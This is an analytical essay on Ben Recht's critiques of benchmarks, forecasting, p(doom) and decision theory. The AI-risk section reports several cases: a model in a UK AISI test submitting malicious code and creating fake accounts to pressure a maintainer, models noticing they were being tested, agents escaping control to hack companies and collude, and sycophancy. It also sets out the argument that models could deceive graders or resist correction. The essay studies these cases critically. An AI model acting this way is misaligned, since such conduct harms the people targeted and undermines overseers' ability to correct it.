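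Hardt is more guarded about benchmarks than Recht. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), he accepts the main criticisms, including the exploitation of annotators and the advantage benchmarks give large companies. He considers it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress, but says the scientific case for them is "far less clear". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues that critics and defenders are both right because they want different things from a score. It lists contamination, protocol bugs and training aimed at the benchmark among the ways a score can mislead. Its cleanest evidence for the defenders is still the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, now seven years old. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) likewise cites the image and Kaggle results, which "deeply surprised" its authors.

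Even if every question is new and secret, it can be unclear what a benchmark measures. ImageNet measured, at least roughly, how well a model could name the object in a photograph, but a test of "reasoning" might measure many things. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release models. Many are presented as broad tests of knowledge or reasoning but consist mostly of science and engineering questions, especially math. The paper concludes that these benchmarks serve market positioning more than measurement, which is close to Recht's description of the GPT-4 release.

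### Users as judges

If exam scores are this unreliable, letting users judge is an appealing alternative. Recht dismisses the "objective statistical evaluations" of coding agents by nonprofits that, he says, share funders with the AI companies. He doesn't name any, but METR is an obvious example of a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

Some of METR's findings support him. METR (2025) reported on AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. Many benchmarks check only whether code passes automatic tests, so they would have counted this work as a success.

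But another METR study from 2025 gives reason not to rely on users' impressions instead. In that randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Coding agents have improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown is no guide to their current effect, but I see no reason to expect better tools to make developers better judges of their own speed.

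Companies that pay for a tool can eventually compare its cost with what they get done, so their spending can reflect more than a first impression. But the buyers are often the managers whose fever dreams Recht makes fun of. He is probably best read as predicting who will judge generative AI, not that they will judge it well. In his October post, he calls the technology more amazing than he had ever imagined and also says that it makes everyone miserable. If he is right, strong sales are poor evidence that users are better off.

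### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers evidence that doesn't depend on leaderboards or customers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid.

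Most of the difficulties with test scores don't arise with this proof. It covers every case the theorem mentions, so the result can't depend on a lucky sample or an overused test set. Contamination isn't a worry either, because there was no known proof for the training data to contain. A skeptic might still suspect AI companies of publicizing whichever famous problems turned out to be easy for their models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who answers that people had named this problem in advance as the one to watch more often than they had named any other.

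The proof is also an exception to Recht's argument that evaluation inevitably becomes statistical prediction, because checking a proof involves no averaging and the standard for a correct proof existed long before the model. But few tasks have such a standard. No program can certify that software is pleasant to maintain or that a tutor has helped a student.

Recht had written about AI and mathematics two months earlier, after OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Applied Pure Mathematics*, Recht (2026) says that he learned nothing about fluids from it, but did learn that the jump from Olympiad problems, which are set for gifted teenagers, to the hardest open problems was "much shorter than I expected". His explanation is that mathematics had long trained people to excel at tests, and that computers trained to maximize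 the same tests ended up solving the great problems too.

This concedes more to benchmarks than he seems to intend. In March he treated exam results largely as a way to impress the public. By September he was saying that a system good at contest problems could, with enough computing power and the right ingredients, solve hard research problems. So in mathematics, the exams had measured something that carried over to new work.

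Recht's remaining objection is that mathematics is about understanding, and that the talents behind it "certainly aren't benchmarkable". The Riemann proof supports him on the difference between proving a result and explaining it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read and ended up with more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Anyone can recheck the Lean file, but outsiders can't study the system that found the proof because Claude's weights and training data remain private.

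## AI risk, forecasts and The Irrational Decision, 2023 to 2026

Some people who build AI systems think AI could kill everyone. Recht has lived among them in the Bay Area for over a decade and has little patience with the idea. In 2019 he compiled a reading list of AI critics for newcomers to the field. One was the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks talk of an AI god deflects engineers' unease about concentrated power and endless growth. In *The Reverent in the Right* (2026), Recht returned to the list and judged that the critiques still hold, though he admits that none of these critics would have expected automated coding to work so well.

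### Chatbots and paperclips

In *The Banal Evil of AI Safety* (August 2025), his angriest post on the subject, Recht accuses OpenAI and the safety-minded people around it of studying imaginary disasters while their products hurt real users. He says they worried about an AI that kills humanity in order to make paperclips, or a robot that kills your pet while fetching your coffee, but ignored decades of warnings about people's attachment to talking machines, dating back to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. He mentions a young adult's suicide, an investor's public psychotic break, and users who grieved for a companion when a company changed its model. He calls the developers' blindness to what harm might mean "unforgivable".

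Anticipating the reply that these are anecdotes, Recht offers "an IRB approved randomized trial showing that chatbots immiserate people" (an IRB is a research ethics board). He doesn't name the trial, but the description fits one that researchers at MIT and OpenAI published in March 2025. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, in text or one of two voice versions, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it, and less social.

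If this is the trial he meant, it doesn't support his claim. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no control group to show whether they ended up more miserable than they would have been without it. The researchers also set only a daily minimum for use, and lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Recht and Rahimi had themselves asked the field for controlled experiments in 2017.

The charge doesn't depend on the trial, though, because a company that learns of a suicide linked to its chatbot has reason to act before anyone runs an experiment. Recht's assumption that worrying about paperclips kept people from noticing such harms is harder to believe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and explained that it had relied too much on their short-term feedback. A system that wins users' approval at their expense, because it was trained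 on that approval, is a mild case of the problem in the paperclip story.

### The case for worrying about takeover

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, starts from the same problem. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote that AIs able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that they also might not.

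The general argument is roughly that gaming the grades and doing the job well mostly look alike while people can check a model's work, but begin to differ as models take on work that people can't check. A sufficiently capable model could then protect its score by deceiving its graders or preventing them from correcting it. Each step is disputable, but Recht's own account of how people chase benchmark scores makes it hard for him to dismiss the worry about gamed grades.

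There is now also some evidence for the later steps. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately.

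The model could recognize the harm and attacked anyway. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model's test results may not carry over to ordinary use if it can distinguish the two, a problem relevant to Recht's work on test sets. However, the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, and pressuring one maintainer is far less serious than taking over the world.

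Other incidents did reach outsiders. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking one year since the book of the same name, describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. The agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources. The writers are campaigners and chose their examples accordingly, but unlike the coffee example, these incidents are not hypothetical.

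Many critics of AI still see extinction risk and ordinary harms as rival concerns. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the technology critic Paris Marx at a book event why people who fear extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centers. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and distracts from ordinary harms. Wennerberg disagrees about the motive and presumes that safety researchers mean what they say.

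Marx has a point about newspapers and legislatures, because their attention is limited. But flattery and hacking can both come from training a model toward a score that stands in for what people want, so work on that problem would help with both. The two camps conflict more sharply over remedies. Recht wants fully open models so that outsiders can audit them for safety. Someone worried about takeover or bioweapons will object that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

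### Forecasting by bookkeeping

By 2026 Recht had turned from what AI safety researchers study to how they argue, especially in their forecasts. In *Fall Semester Announcements* (2026), he announced a graduate seminar called "Forecasting: A Critical Retrospective". He joked that, according to popular forecasts, he should go to the gym and prepare for "robot enslavement in the salt mines", but his serious question was why people want to be certain about the future.

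Much of the seminar concerned the logical relation between understanding a system and predicting it. Someone who understands a system should be able to predict it, at least for a while. Recht says the converse, that someone who predicts well must understand, is provably false, though many people believe it. His proof is defensive forecasting, a method that makes forecasts score well by correcting past errors, with no model of what is being forecast. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer devised it in 2005, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an elementary version.

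Suppose a forecaster must state the chance of rain each day, and the judges check only that the average forecast matches the share of days with rain. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the forecast. The forecaster keeps a running sum S of the errors y − p. If S is above zero, it has rained more than forecast, so the forecaster next states 1. Otherwise the forecaster states 0.

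| Day | S before | Forecast p | Rain y | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster's rule only repeats the previous day's weather. The forecasts average 50%, and it rained on 50% of the days, so the record is perfect by the judges' standard, even though the forecaster was wrong on six days out of eight.

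It works for any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent who sees each forecast first. After each day, the square of the running error becomes

(S + y − p)² = S² + 2(y − p)S + (y − p)²

The rule picks p so that the middle term is never positive. When S is above zero, it sets p = 1, so y − p can't be positive. Otherwise it sets p = 0, so y − p can't be negative. Each day therefore adds at most 1 to the square, and after T days the average forecast is within 1/√T of the average outcome. In this simple case the gap is even smaller, at most 1/T.

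Matching the average is still a long way from calibration, which requires events given 70% to happen about 70% of the time. In the table, it rained on one of the four days with a forecast of 100%, and on three of the four with a forecast of 0%. To fix this, the forecaster keeps track of errors at each level of forecast. For any candidate forecast p, let W(p) be the sum of past errors, with the most weight on occasions when the forecast was close to p. Then:

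1. If W(1) is zero or more, forecast 1.
2. If W(0) is zero or less, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise W is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it crosses zero somewhere in between. Find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, and forecast it.

Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts near 30% and too seldom after forecasts near 60%. The errors on the two sides might cancel at 45%, so forecasting 45% makes the product (y − p)·W(p) zero whether or not it rains. The same algebra as before then keeps the weighted errors small, and over many rounds the forecasts become at least approximately calibrated, even though the forecaster knows nothing about the weather.

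Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that a forecaster could be well calibrated while knowing nothing about the events being forecast, and Perdomo and Recht extend the method to many other measures. In *Calibrated Games* (2026), a lecture post that Theory of Computing Report republished, Recht says he got puzzled looks when he first taught this, as if he were doing card tricks, and he thinks that was the correct reaction.

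Recht goes further in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026), saying that all the usual metrics can be maximized without a "world model". These include proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. He points out that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, give advice that needs little expertise: find similar past events, compute how often they turned out a certain way, then adjust a little.

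"Maximized" is too strong. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Over the eight days above, a forecaster who said 50% every day would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.25. Repeating the previous day's weather would score 0.75, and knowing when it would rain would score zero. Defensive forecasting guarantees low regret on such scores, which means doing nearly as well as the best strategy, in hindsight, from a set specified in advance. If that set contains only constant forecasts, the guaranteed score is roughly 0.25, so an uninformed forecaster isn't guaranteed to match an informed one.

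Calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster has useful information. A long lead over rivals on the same questions is stronger evidence, though it may not show understanding. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which fits Recht's description of a good forecaster as a mechanical pattern recognizer. Alexander thinks the open problem is how far this success extends to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chances of a stock market crash. Questions about the end of the world are even further from the traditional kind.

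### p(doom)

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put his chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg quotes, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI will stop people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests that people who find the considerations too tangled "just make up a number".

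Recht explains what is odd about these numbers using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between probability as a frequency and probability as a degree of belief. In *Matters of Degree* (2026), he complains that forecasters move from one to the other as if there were agreed rules for doing so. This does little harm in weather forecasting, where a forecaster makes thousands of predictions and anyone can count how often it rained. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it. The bookkeeping trick is useless here because there are no past errors to correct. A good record on elections doesn't help much either, because it proves little about understanding.

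This is a sound reason not to treat 10% or 20% as a measurement, but not a reason to think the risk is small. The mathematics concerns what one can infer from a forecaster's scores, so a p(doom) of 0.1% is just as hard to check.

*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026), class notes from November 17, compares AI forecasters to the population alarmists of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in that decade, and *The Limits to Growth* supported similar fears with a computer simulation called World3. In both cases, Recht says, people extended an exponential curve to disaster and used computers to look objective. He shares the worry of Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy, that such numbers turn a political decision into a technical one and shut out non-experts.

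The comparison shows that forecasts of doom based on extrapolation can be badly wrong. It is a biased guide to extinction, because nobody could survive to see such a forecast come true, so every past one was bound to look foolish. Recht is also less dismissive than the comparison suggests, because he admits that he is more sympathetic to climate activists, who use similar language about exponentials and tipping points.

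Recht's most original claim is that scenarios like *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", drawn from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes in detail how AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. Admirers point out how much of it has come true. Recht replies that companies with trillions of dollars set out to build these things, so their partial success does not make the scenario an impressive prediction. In *The Reverent in the Right* he adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already listed the capabilities a rogue AI would need, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research, and that Anthropic is building a machine to have exactly those capabilities. He also points to predictions in *AI 2027* that were wrong, such as the stock market being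 up 30% this year.

This argument works well for the first half of the scenario. Automated coding was in Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2021, so its arrival is little evidence of anyone's foresight. The argument works badly for the second half. In one version of the ending, which Wennerberg quotes, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and drones kill the survivors. No company is aiming for that. The forecasters warn that a company might build what it intends and then fail to control it, and a well-funded plan to build it makes that more of a concern. Recht avoids this objection by saying that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", but Hubinger's warning reads much more like fear than ambition.

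Recht gives no probability of his own, but he says the technologists' desires "are what should scare us" and that the situation doesn't feel like one "that ends well for any of us". He calls coding agents amazing technology in the same post and urges his newly rich friends at Anthropic to quit.

Recht's alternative to forecasting is to imagine what might happen and prepare for it. Nobody can predict the date of an earthquake, but knowing roughly how often they occur helps people write building codes. He concludes from the whole seminar that success comes from this sort of planning. Even *AI 2027* could be read as an example, since it is a story about what might go wrong. In *Qualitative Forecasts* (2026) he speaks well of "reference narratives", the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's term for stories that express people's realistic expectations. Those stories draw on experience, and he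 could fairly say that nobody has experience of superintelligence, though this also means that nobody can rule it out from experience.

### Decisions scored by averages

*The Irrational Decision*, which Princeton University Press published in March 2026, gives the history behind these complaints. In the 1940s, mathematicians wanted to design computers to make ideal decisions under uncertainty. They settled on a definition of rationality that treats every decision as a statistical question of risk. A rational decision-maker lists the possible outcomes, assigns each a probability and a loss, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked causes 5, carrying it is the rational choice whenever the chance of rain is above one in five.

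Recht follows this idea through optimization, game theory, statistical testing and machine learning. He grants that it has been valuable for making computers faster and regulating drugs. He objects to applying it to human problems where the outcomes are hard to list and the costs have no common scale.

The most serious challenge to Recht's position comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whom he admires. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The rules did as well or better in all but one. In a later review of 136 such studies, the experts did clearly better in only eight.

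Recht's explanation is that the scoring method determines whether the rule or the doctor wins. Suppose 100 patients have the same facts in their files, and 70 of them will recover. A rule that predicts recovery for everyone is right 70 times. A doctor who overrides it for 20 patients must be right about more than ten of them to beat it. If the doctor is right about eight, the total falls to 66. Statistical rules are built to get many answers right across similar cases, so counting correct answers favors the rule.

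That explains the result, but the result still matters. The four extra mistakes mean that four more people get a wrong prognosis, and a hospital that treats thousands of patients has good reason to care about the total. Someone who rejects averages in such a case should be able to say what benefit of the doctor's judgment justifies the extra errors.

Meehl himself accepted that a rule should sometimes be overridden, as when a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight and you learn that he has just broken his leg. Recht finds more support in the work of psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters, doctors and chess players decide. They recognize a situation from experience, quickly imagine how it will unfold, and act. Recht spent six months trying to build machine learning systems that worked like this before concluding that human pattern recognition isn't the minimization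 of average error. Today's models can do much that he couldn't get a machine to do then, so his failure is weak evidence of a permanent gap between people and machines.

His case is stronger for decisions that are hard because of what people value. He would leave these to human judgment, morality and democratic argument. Whether to build superintelligence is such a decision. It comes up only once, so it can't be scored by an average over many cases, and even an accurate p(doom) wouldn't settle how much danger a few companies should be allowed to impose on everyone else.
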